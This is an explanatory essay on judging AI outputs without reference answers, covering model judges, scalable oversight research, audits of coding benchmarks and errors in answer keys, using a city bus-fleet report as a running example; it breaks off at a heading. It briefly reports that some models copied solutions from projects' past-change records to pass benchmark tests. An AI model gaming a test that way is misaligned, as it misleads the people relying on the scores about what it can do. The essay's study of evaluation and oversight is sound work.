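# Judging AI outputs without a reference answer: how people and models can check each other

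## What it means to judge an output without a reference answer

AI systems now write research reports, give advice, draft designs and review other people's work. Most of these outputs have no answer key. A teacher marking a sum knows the right total beforehand, but someone judging a research report has only the question, the report and whatever else they can find out. Researchers call this kind of assessment reference-free evaluation. People and AI models can both do it, and some recent work looks at how they can do it together by checking each other.

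Suppose a city's transport department asks an AI system whether the city should replace its 200 diesel buses with battery-electric ones. Within an hour the department has a thirty-page report with sixty citations, a table of costs over fifteen years, a section on how batteries perform in cold winters, and a recommendation to convert half the fleet now and decide on the rest in 2032. The writing is clear and the tone is confident. How could the department tell whether the report is good?

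An official has no correct report to compare this one with, but some parts are easy to check. The official can open the sixty sources to see whether they exist and contain the figures attributed to them, and use a spreadsheet to check whether the cost table adds up. But a report can pass both checks and still be bad. It may omit the most important trial, rely on a battery-life estimate that doesn't hold below freezing, or answer a question the council never asked.

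### The basic terms

*Ground truth* is the fact that would settle whether a judgment is right, if such a fact exists and someone can know it when they make the judgment. For example, there is a ground truth about whether the national statistics office published the diesel price in the cost table. A *reference answer* is a stored answer or solution that people or programs assume is right and compare outputs against. A fleet study that a consultancy had already written for the same city could serve as one. A *correctness measure* is a procedure that marks an output right or wrong by an objective standard, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers: given 15 and 20, it is wrong unless it returns 5. *Reference-free evaluation* means judging an output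 from the task and the output alone, as when a transport engineer reads the department's question and the bus report and writes down what is wrong with the report.

A reference answer can differ from the truth. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, describes SPOT, a test built from 83 scientific papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors have acknowledged. A model reads a paper and lists the errors it finds. If it finds a real error that is missing from the acknowledged list, the scoring counts the finding as a false alarm, so the share of findings that match the list can differ from the share that are true. The survey notes a documented case of a real error being scored this way.

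CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that builds AI tools for scientists, lists three assumptions behind ordinary machine-learning tests: a definitive correct answer exists, the set of possible outputs is finite, and each prediction is clearly right or wrong. All three hold for a spam filter, but none holds for the bus report as a whole. The report could be written in endless ways, and a single page can be accurate about prices, vague about charging and misleading about winter.

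### Three ways for a reference to be missing

The bus report contains three different situations that people often treat as one when they say of such a report that "there is no right answer".

Sometimes the answer exists but nobody available can establish it. A battery engineer with the raw data and a month to spare could settle whether the battery-life estimate follows from the trial data, but the department has neither the engineer nor the time. Huyen compares this to a student having to evaluate a teacher's solution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples: a person trying to tell how good a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo is, and a lawyer reviewing an AI-written contract of several thousand pages. Checking the whole contract would take even expert lawyers a very long time, but if a second AI system points to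 a possible flaw in a few particular lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether it is a real one.

In such cases, judges benefit from anything that helps them find the answer, such as more time, a specialist, a second, independent calculation, or a pointer to the step that fails. Counting votes helps much less. If nine judges approve the battery estimate and a tenth shows that someone entered Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius, the tenth is right.

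Other parts of the report depend on facts that do not exist yet. No specialist can establish today what electricity will cost in 2035, or whether converting half the fleet will have saved money. Scientific peer review has the same difficulty. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers have no reliable ground truth for a paper's significance when they must decide on it. Readers can still check the reasoning, however. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a system that predicts the later impact of papers. Three experienced reviewers read 40 rejected submissions together with the system's written rationales and rated whether each manuscript supported the rationale's claims, giving an average of 3.85 on a scale of 1 to 5. This rating does not show whether the predictions are accurate, and the paper cautions that it does not establish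 that the stated reasons drove the model's ratings.

For such matters, the useful evidence is how sound the argument was at the time and the track record of the person or system that produced it. CAS recommends building such a record from history by restricting a system to what people knew before a discovery and seeing whether it can reconstruct the reasoning. One of its examples is from 1986, when Don Swanson connected two separate bodies of literature and inferred that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's disease. The transport department could similarly ask the same AI system for a bus report on a city that bought electric buses in 2015, using only data from that year. The result would be evidence more about the system than about the current report. The department would also need to take care to keep later knowledge out, and one city's outcome could be luck.

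On some questions, reasonable people differ and no single answer exists. The recommendation trades cleaner air near schools against higher fares. Thirty pages may be too long for a councillor and too short for the depot manager. CAS describes a panel of experts who read the same text and disagree without being mistaken, because one cares most about factual precision and another about completeness. Neither adding specialists nor waiting until 2035 will resolve this. The relevant evidence is what the report's intended readers value, which criteria they agreed on beforehand, and how much their judgments vary. If ten judges split evenly over the recommendation, the split is a finding that an average score would hide.

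Confusing these situations causes practical problems. A department that treats the air-versus-fares question as a technical one will keep paying for expert opinions that cannot settle it. If it treats the battery estimate as a matter of opinion, it may outvote the one person who found the mistake. Even careful classifications can miss the distinction. Wang and colleagues sort review criteria by how much evidence exists at decision time, and they put significance and clarity in the same bottom category. But significance can only be judged later, while clarity depends on who is reading, and an editor could test it now by asking a few readers.

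### Judges, critiques and verdicts

A *human judge* is a person who assesses an output, and a *model judge* is an AI model that does so. Either can produce a *critique*, which is a written account of an output's strengths and faults, or a *verdict*, which is a score or decision. For example, "The cost table leaves out the new grid connection at the depot" belongs to a critique, while "six out of ten" and "not fit for the council" are verdicts. Without a reference answer, a critique is usually more valuable than a verdict because it gives someone else something specific to check, such as whether the table includes the grid connection.

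*Mutual scrutiny* is an arrangement in which people and models check each other's judgments before those judgments count towards a decision. Suppose the transport engineer writes that the report ignores the cost of chargers. A model judge checks the report and points to a line on page 14 where the chargers appear. The model judge has also marked the winter section as unsupported, but the engineer opens the cited trial and finds that it covers exactly the winter temperatures in question. Both mistakes are caught before the department relies on them.

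This differs from a model judging alone, even when people have tested the model first. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written financial reports, compared model judges with human experts on a sample, found them consistent enough, and then used the models to screen evaluation criteria at scale without experts. People had tested the judges in general, but no one had to check their individual judgments afterward. This makes the method less expensive but gives up human review of each judgment.

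Mutual scrutiny also differs from a person approving a model's verdict, because approval leaves the person's own judgment unexamined. The approval also shows little if the person saw the model's answer first and had no independent basis for disagreeing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with the help of an AI assistant. Showing them the assistant's explanation, confidence and label led to *over-reliance*, meaning that they followed its advice where it was wrong and they would have done better unaided. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better. So the order and form in which a person receives a model's judgment partly determine whether the person checks it at all.

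When a person and a model check each other, there is still no ground truth to check against. Wang and colleagues treat agreement between the two as additional support for a judgment, but they state explicitly that it does not show the judgment is correct. For example, the engineer and the model may both have missed the Fahrenheit error.

### From translation scores to scalable oversight

Much of the early work on scoring machine-written text comes from machine translation. BLEU, published in 2002, measures how many short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in one or more human translations, and penalizes translations that are too short. ROUGE, from 2004, does roughly the reverse for summaries, measuring how much of a human-written summary appears in the machine's. Both need a reference and measure resemblance to it, so a correct translation in different words can score badly.

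References are also expensive, and for some tasks, such as conversation, it is unclear what a reference would be. Researchers therefore developed metrics that don't need them, an approach also known as quality estimation (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*). One method is to train a model on many human ratings of translations to predict the rating from the source sentence and the translation alone.

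*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that a reference-free metric for translation is in effect a translation system itself. A reference-based metric compares the output with a reference as well as the input, while a reference-free metric uses only the input and the output, both of which the system being graded also had. One can therefore produce translations by searching for the output with the highest score. Using the metric to grade another system amounts to measuring how closely that system's output resembles the metric's own. In one example, a German sentence describes a man who is not ill but has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat. One metric gave the human translation −1.6 and "he has only one powerful cat" −0.4, where higher is better. The paper concludes that such metrics are useful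 for diagnosing systems but should not be used to measure progress.

The objection seems right for a judge that sees only the input and the output. It is weaker against a judge that gets new information by running code, opening the cited sources or asking an engineer who has worked in a bus depot. References are still useful even in translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition that had just merged its reference-based and reference-free tracks. Large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems, but older metrics that compare a translation with a reference were best at scoring individual passages. The second result surprised the organisers, who could not fully explain it.

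General-purpose model judges date from 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of them, compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then a leading model, with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public on open-ended chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This was agreement about preferences, not correctness. In a small test on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but a high agreement rate alone still cannot show whether a judge is correct.

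A separate line of work, which began with a worry about the future, studies *scalable oversight*. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot to consult. The people did about 10 percentage points better than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points better than they had done without it. The researchers could measure these gains because the questions had known answers.

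Researchers at Google DeepMind now prefer the term *amplified oversight* because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of items. Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit on the correct decision. This goal assumes that a correct decision exists, so it suits the battery estimate well but suits the choice between cleaner air and lower fares less well.

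### Practice in 2026

Evaluators of AI-written research reports now mostly use model judges, usually with some human-made standard. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI research system, gives results on several current benchmarks. One provides the model judge with reference reports for 100 tasks in 22 fields. Another has 9,430 small pass-or-fail criteria, derived from experts' investigative articles and refined in more than 400 hours of expert review. A list of such criteria is called a *rubric*. *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses expert reports more loosely, to learn which analyses a given type of report should contain. For example, studies of other cities' fleets could show that a bus report needs a section on depot charging, but not what that section should conclude. Whether the report's arguments are valid is a separate question, as the paper acknowledges.

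People mostly check the criteria or the model judges. In *CompareDR* (2026), three reviewers decided whether to keep, revise or remove each proposed criterion, and agreed unanimously in 93% of cases. Human reviewers also compared pairs of reports without seeing the machine's judgments. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled how well 12 reports met their criteria, and their 3,695 labels served as the reference for measuring three model judges. In *MetaRigor* (2026), two people and two models separately scored AI-written meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on the same seven weighted criteria.

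In the first two designs, models are judged by how well they match human labels. That is reasonable if the people are right, but they may not be on questions like the battery estimate. Checking in both directions has been tested much less. Wang and colleagues tried it on one borderline conference submission, with people assessing a model's critique and a model assessing people's critiques. The trial showed that the process can run from start to finish, but one submission is too few to tell whether it leads to better decisions.

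## Finding which parts of a task have an objective measure, and testing that measure

"Is the bus report good?" has no objective measure, but many of the smaller questions within it do. The transport department can start by splitting the task into criteria and asking, for each one, what evidence would show whether the report meets it and whether anyone can get that evidence before the council votes. Some criteria can be checked reliably before the vote, others only partly, and others not until long after it.

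Wang and colleagues did this sorting for scientific papers. They drew ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewer guidelines, mostly from computer science, and placed each in one of three categories. A criterion is "relatively reliable" if the submission contains most of the necessary evidence, "limited" if reviewers can get some of it, depending on their knowledge, effort and resources, and "unavailable" if nobody can observe it during the review. The last column of the table adds a similar question about the bus report.

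| Criterion for a paper | Ground truth at decision time | Similar question about the bus report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting completeness | Relatively reliable | Does the report give its sources, dates and assumptions? |
| Technical correctness | Limited | Does the battery-life estimate follow from the trial data? |
| Adequacy of the method | Limited | Is a fifteen-year cost comparison the right analysis? |
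| Sufficiency of the literature review | Limited | Does the report omit an important trial? |
| Reproducibility | Limited | Could someone else rebuild the cost table? |
| Ethics | Limited | Would the plan hurt the poorest passengers most? |
| Novelty | Unavailable | Does the report tell the department anything new? |
| Significance | Unavailable | Will converting half the fleet have been worthwhile? |
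| Fit with the venue | Unavailable | Does the report suit the decision the council faces? |
| Clarity | Unavailable | Will councillors understand it? |

Only one criterion in ten reaches the top category. Even for those criteria, a person may still have to judge whether an omission matters, because the category describes how much evidence is available.

A criterion can change category when the task changes. Novelty is hard to establish for a paper because it depends on how much of the literature a reviewer knows and on what counts as a real advance, but the department can tell whether the report contains anything it didn't already know. Reproducibility is limited for papers partly because authors promise code and data that turn out to be incomplete. The department can refuse to accept the report until it has the spreadsheet behind the cost table, which makes reproducibility much easier to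 check. Before settling for "partly checkable", it helps to ask what extra material would make a full check possible.

Many criteria also need a second split. "The costs are right" covers at least four questions: whether the cited source gives that diesel price, whether the rows add up, whether the discount rate is reasonable, and whether electricity will cost what the report assumes. An official can answer the first two in an hour. An economist can narrow down the third, and nobody can answer the fourth before 2035. If the department gives the whole criterion one label, it may skip the two easy checks because the label is "partly checkable", or trust a bad forecast because the label is "checkable" and the addition is correct.

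### Three questions about a research report

The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists. Two people who look it up in a library catalogue or database will nearly always agree. But people often skip easy checks. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero found 100 confirmed made-up citations in more than fifty papers, each of which had passed review by three to five experts. Only about 1% of the papers were affected, but a short automated search would have caught the made-up citations.

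*DRBench* (2025), a test of AI research agents on business tasks, includes this check in its scoring. A finding counts as unfactual if it has no citation or cites a source that does not exist. The rule makes sense for a borrowed fact such as the diesel price, but it would be too strict for a total that the bus report calculates from its own table.

A citation can name a real source and give its details correctly even though the source does not support the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which is about student dissertations, makes this the third level of its scale of fabrication. A database search cannot detect this fault, because that requires reading the source.

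Evaluators mostly give that reading to model judges. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), a model judge compares each claim with its cited source and gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The report's score is the average. If the bus report had 59 supported claims and one unsupported claim about winter range, it would score 0.97, even if the whole recommendation depended on that claim. *DRBench* retrieves the five passages of the cited document that seem most relevant, and the model judge decides from those. This saves a lot of reading, but the judge can miss a qualification elsewhere in the document.

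People find this work hard too. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a study in which specialists with PhD-level training verified claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers had mixed in claims whose answers they already knew, and the unaided specialists got 60.8% of those right. A sentence in such a report can be hard to check because it may combine several sources or make a comparison that appears in none of them. The 60.8% figure probably understates how well people do on ordinary claims. The underlying paper, *DeepFact* (2026), explains that 120 of the 143 known-answer claims in its test set were adversarial, meaning designed to be hard to check. "The source supports the claim" therefore belongs in the middle category. There is usually a right answer, but a single reading by one expert does not reliably establish it.

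The third question, whether the report's question was worth asking, has no comparable check. The department asked about battery-electric buses, and perhaps it should have asked about bus lanes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in physics. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question of it and turned that question into a calculation. Physicists partly agree on which problems are interesting but are far from a consensus.

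### How correctness measures work

The department can choose among several correctness measures for the checkable parts. The simplest is *exact match*, in which a program passes an output if it is identical to a stored answer. An output that passes is therefore right only if the stored answer is right. The question must also have just one right answer, in one agreed form, or the program will reject correct outputs, such as "50%" when the stored answer is "half". The answer must also be hard to guess or look up, or a pass will show nothing about the work behind it.

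Requiring answers in one agreed form can cause grading errors even in mathematics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to find the tension in a rope around three identical balls on a smooth surface, with a fourth ball on top. Each ball has weight P. A model answered P/(3√6), while the stored answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second. The automatic grader, which measures how many edits turn one expression into the other, gave the model zero.

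Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for numbers instead of formulas. One physicist had contributed a question about the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The researchers added values for the particle's mass, its speed and the properties of the material, and asked for two numbers. Equivalent formulas produce the same numbers, so a program can compare answers without a model judge having to decide whether two formulas match. The numbers are also hard to guess.

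*Unit tests* check computer code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. *Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a task to write a function that cuts out part of a text while treating an emoji as a single character. In one test, the function must return "hel" when it takes the first three characters of "hello". People had written 26 such tests. Code that passes gives the right results on the tested inputs, but it may still fail on others or be hard for another programmer to understand. The tests are a valid measure only if they cover everything the task requires and accept every solution it allows. The task description must also mention each requirement that the tests enforce, and the programmer must have no way to copy the answer.

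*Proof checkers*, such as Lean, give a much stronger guarantee than test suites, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases rather than a fixed list. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the checker confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Formal checking can also expose errors that human readers missed. According to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, Joseph Tooby-Smith found an error in the published physics literature while formalizing a result in Lean.

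The guarantee applies to the formal statement, so people must check that the statement expresses what they meant and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. Chandra and colleagues cite the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came out in September 2026 with a formal proof. People can trust the derivation without following every line, but someone has to read the statement and confirm that it is the prize problem. Similarly, a planner could prove that forty chargers are enough for a timetable in which every bus returns by midnight, but the proof would not apply on a night when snow delays half the fleet.

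The fourth measure, *grading against a reference answer*, suits answers in ordinary prose. A person or a model judge reads the output and decides whether it agrees with the reference. This allows for different wording, but a pass means only that this judge found the output consistent with this reference. The reference must be right and broad enough to allow other good answers, and the judge must use it. If the department graded the bus report against a consultancy's earlier study, it might mark down a sound recommendation because the consultants had reached a different one.

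### What passing tests leaves out

Unit tests are among the most widely used of these measures. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent proposes a code change for each problem, and an automated grader tests it. In real projects, experienced programmers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. In March 2026, METR published a comparison of these two standards to check how well unit tests predict what people accept.

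Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The maintainers worked in GitHub, the website where they normally review code, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted the change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated grader. The researchers included 31 that had failed to see whether the tests were rejecting good work, which happened on only one of the 27 problems involved. In the main analysis, the researchers assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

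The researchers also slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Some of the rejections of AI-written code must therefore reflect the strictness or inconsistency of the reviewers. Without the human-written controls, the researchers would have attributed all of those rejections to the models. To adjust, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

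On average, the automated pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Poor code quality was one common reason for rejection, and standards for that vary between projects. But maintainers also rejected changes that passed the tests yet broke other code or did not solve the problem.

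The size of the gap is less certain than the decimal suggests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones. With only 47 controls, the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would still leave a gap of roughly 16 to 30 points. The published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

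Some conditions of the study favoured the models, and others did not. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed automated tests, and they were told to overlook missing tests. But each agent had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The maintainers also lacked some of the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognized some of the old human changes. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents could not write acceptable code. Models seemed to improve more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, by about 9.6 percentage points a year. When the researchers kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

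The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and its oldest from mid-2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often maintainers would accept code from current models. The method is still useful. Reviewers judge a sample of passes alongside human work that has already been accepted, without knowing who wrote what. This makes the results easier to interpret than those of METR's earlier trial, in which staff reviewed 15 changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to use. Only four of those changes had passed the tests, and the staff had no human-written controls to check how strict they were being.

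The transport department could use this idea before rejecting the AI-written report for thin treatment of charging. It could remove the names from an older consultancy report that the council had found useful and give it to the same reviewers. If they rejected that one too, it would suggest that their rejections are a poor guide to whether a report is useful.

### Auditing the tests themselves

The maintainers' study examined what the tests missed, assuming the tests themselves were correct. But tests are sometimes wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped using that benchmark because of contamination, meaning that test material had entered models' training data. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year after auditing that benchmark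 too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which used models and people at several stages. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 then ran in parallel.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code. They could run tests, examine why models had failed, and check neighbouring code to see whether a competent programmer would have worked out a missing detail. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

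In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the problem description, the tests and the original human solution before seeing the automated analysis, and then assigned labels and severity ratings. Disagreements went to further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. When the agent review assigned a type of fault to a task, the engineers agreed in 74% of cases.

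The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests were too strict and rejected working code for lacking a detail that wasn't in the instructions. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too weak and passed incomplete solutions. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. The difference matters because weak tests produce passes, so an investigation that starts from failures is unlikely to find them.

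Having the engineers judge first was a sensible protection against over-reliance on the analysis. But they assigned the published labels after seeing it, so we can't tell from the counts how often it changed someone's mind. A larger weakness is that both reviews covered only flagged tasks. An engineer who sees only flagged tasks has reason to expect a fault in each, and "not broken" was not the most common label for any of them. Mixing in a few dozen tasks believed to be sound, without telling the engineers, would have served the same purpose as METR's human-written controls. It would also have given some idea of how many faults remain among the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

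An independent audit of the entire set, described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives some support to OpenAI's estimate. It put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is lower than OpenAI's overall figure of about 30%, but the two results are compatible because the audit counted only tasks that are ambiguous or have tests that are too narrow, and left out those with weak tests.

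A high score can be as good a reason to inspect a test as a low one. Within eight months, the best pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. At 80.3%, a model fails about 144 of 731 tasks, which is fewer than either count of broken tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 that the agent review judged broken. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. In others, the model must have supplied details missing from the instructions, by guessing correctly, using the surrounding code or having seen the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

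### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes too, and capable models now expose many of them. Ansari and colleagues wondered why leading models scored poorly on physics benchmarks when physicists found them so useful. They asked physics faculty and graduate researchers to examine apparent failures in their own specialties and decide whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. A benchmark error could be a wrong answer in the key or a question that lacked a necessary assumption. On three benchmarks made from existing exercises and exams, the experts traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to the grader or the benchmark and the other four to the model.

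Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions contributed by specialists. After experts corrected its physics questions, the average score of the model GPT-5.6-Sol on them rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The experts had removed 86 of the 202 questions, so the two scores are for different sets. On four of the six benchmarks in the audit, the experts checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they didn't check cases where the model had given the same wrong answer as the benchmark. Such an audit can show that a score is too low, but it is unlikely to show that a score is too high.

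Chandra and colleagues built a new test more carefully and still found errors in its answer key. They collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The contributors had to supply a known solution that was easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model, solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and run code.

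At first the model seemed to have done worse, because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original human solutions. After the specialists corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers widened the answer key to accept the choices the models had made.

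In physics, such corrections are fairly trustworthy, because a specialist who has seen where a calculation goes wrong can redo it. But here too, disagreement prompted the recheck. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems. If a tool and the tested model made the same mistake, their answers would match and the problem would count as solved. These are *shared errors*, mistakes that two judges make on the same items, so that their agreement hides them. A partial remedy is to recheck a random sample of the passes as well as the failures, preferably by a different method.

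### Giving a model judge the answer

A correct reference answer can greatly improve a model's judgments, and an incorrect one can make them much worse. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using mathematics, reasoning and finance questions that have definite answers. Analysts with degrees in finance-related subjects labelled 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Model judges then did the same, or picked the correct response from a pair. The judges had no reference, a reference they had written themselves, or one written by a person.

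The researchers measured agreement with the analysts on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, when it chose between a correct and an incorrect response.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer itself | Questions it got wrong itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
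| A person's answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it could not answer itself, a reference answer it had written did not help, but one written by a person made it nearly as good a judge as it was on the easy questions. Today's models can answer far more of these questions, though the same problem should recur on any questions that are too hard for the judge.

Part of the benefit may come from the study's design, because the analysts also had the human-written references when they labelled the responses. A mistake in a reference would mislead both analysts and judges, and their shared error would look like agreement. This is a small worry here because the researchers had verified each answer in their new finance set at least twice. It would be a larger worry for a department that used a single unchecked study as its reference.

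The quality of the reference mattered more than who wrote it. When Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o's own answers as references, keeping only those that people had confirmed as correct, agreement was 0.61, not clearly different from 0.69 with human-written references on the same questions. When they introduced an error into the human references, agreement fell to 0.21, lower than when the judge had no reference (0.46) or one from an unrelated question (0.50). People can therefore save time by checking model-written references instead of writing their own, but they cannot safely skip the check. In MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning references were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

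A judge may also have the reference and ignore it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions from four collections and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. For example, the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might change from Gianluigi Buffon to someone who had never played football. They asked thirteen model judges whether sentences naming one person or the other were correct according to the reference. The judge only has to compare two names, so it needs no knowledge of football.

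Many judges followed what they had learned in training instead of the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 59.8 points, from 96.0% to 36.2%, and GPT-4o's fell by 48.7. Most often, the judges rejected a sentence that matched the reference. The drop almost vanished when the swapped answer matched what the judge had learned, so the judges had understood the task. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

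Lee and colleagues present this as a basic limitation of model judges, and found that larger models were not consistently better. But their results suggest that newer reasoning models have largely overcome it. GPT-5, released in 2025, never lost more than 2.8 points. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers lost at most 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. An organisation that uses a small or older model as a judge should still test it with a few deliberately swapped answers.

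Whether a judge should always follow the reference is less clear. If the diesel price changed last month, the judge should use the new price in the reference rather than the old one from its training. But if the reference mistakenly gives a triangle's area as 0, a judge that follows it will mark correct answers wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw cases in which a judge correctly identified a wrong reference and overruled it. When a judge overrules a reference without saying so, however, nobody can tell whether the reference or the judge was wrong. It is safer to ask the judge for a verdict that follows the reference and a separate note to a person if the reference looks wrong.

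Amazon's researchers based an audit procedure on such notes in the study where unaided specialists had judged 60.8% of the known claims correctly. When their AI fact checker's verdict differed from the stored one, the fact checker had to submit evidence and a written reason. An auditor, who could be one of the same specialists, compared these with the reasons for the stored verdict. If the fact checker's case was stronger, the researchers changed the benchmark before scoring the fact checker. After three rounds of audits, the accuracy of the stored verdicts on the known claims had risen to 90.9%.

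The researchers attribute the rise to the specialists' new role, since comparing two specific arguments is easier than searching for evidence from scratch. But the audits also brought in more expert time and new evidence, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the role itself. The extra time was modest, though. *DeepFact* reports that the three audit rounds together took only 34.5% of the experts' total effort, and the first round of labelling took the rest.

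When a model helps revise the benchmark that will measure it, its repeated challenges can pull the benchmark towards its own way of reasoning and searching. The hidden claims with known answers give some protection, since they show whether the revisions are making the verdicts more accurate. *DeepFact* also has experts audit the benchmark again once revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

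## Writing the criteria and choosing how judges answer

After the objective checks, the transport department still has to judge whether the bus report deals adequately with winter, chooses a sensible analysis and will make sense to councillors. A study of photography suggests it would be a mistake to judge these qualities by paying an expert to write a second report and measuring how closely the AI's version resembles it.

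Photographers post pictures on the Reddit forum r/photocritique, and other members comment on them. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models critique 1,227 of these photographs, then used four similarity measures to compare the models' critiques with three human critiques of each photograph.

The scores depended heavily on things other than quality. When the researchers asked the model Gemma-4-31B for shorter critiques, its word-overlap score rose from 0.101 to 0.163, above the 0.147 that human critiques scored when compared with each other. On a measure of whether two texts cover similar topics, most scores were around 0.6, and hiding the photograph from a model lowered its score by only 0.03 on average. The model could still produce a similar-sounding critique from the photographer's title and description. But two people and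 four model judges who read pairs of critiques rated a model's critique and a human's as mostly different in substance.

A critique, like a translation, can differ from the reference and still be good. These results show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee quality either. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found in *AesCanvas* that similarity scores only partly capture the quality of a critique, although AI models wrote the reference critiques in that study.

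### Making a criterion judgeable

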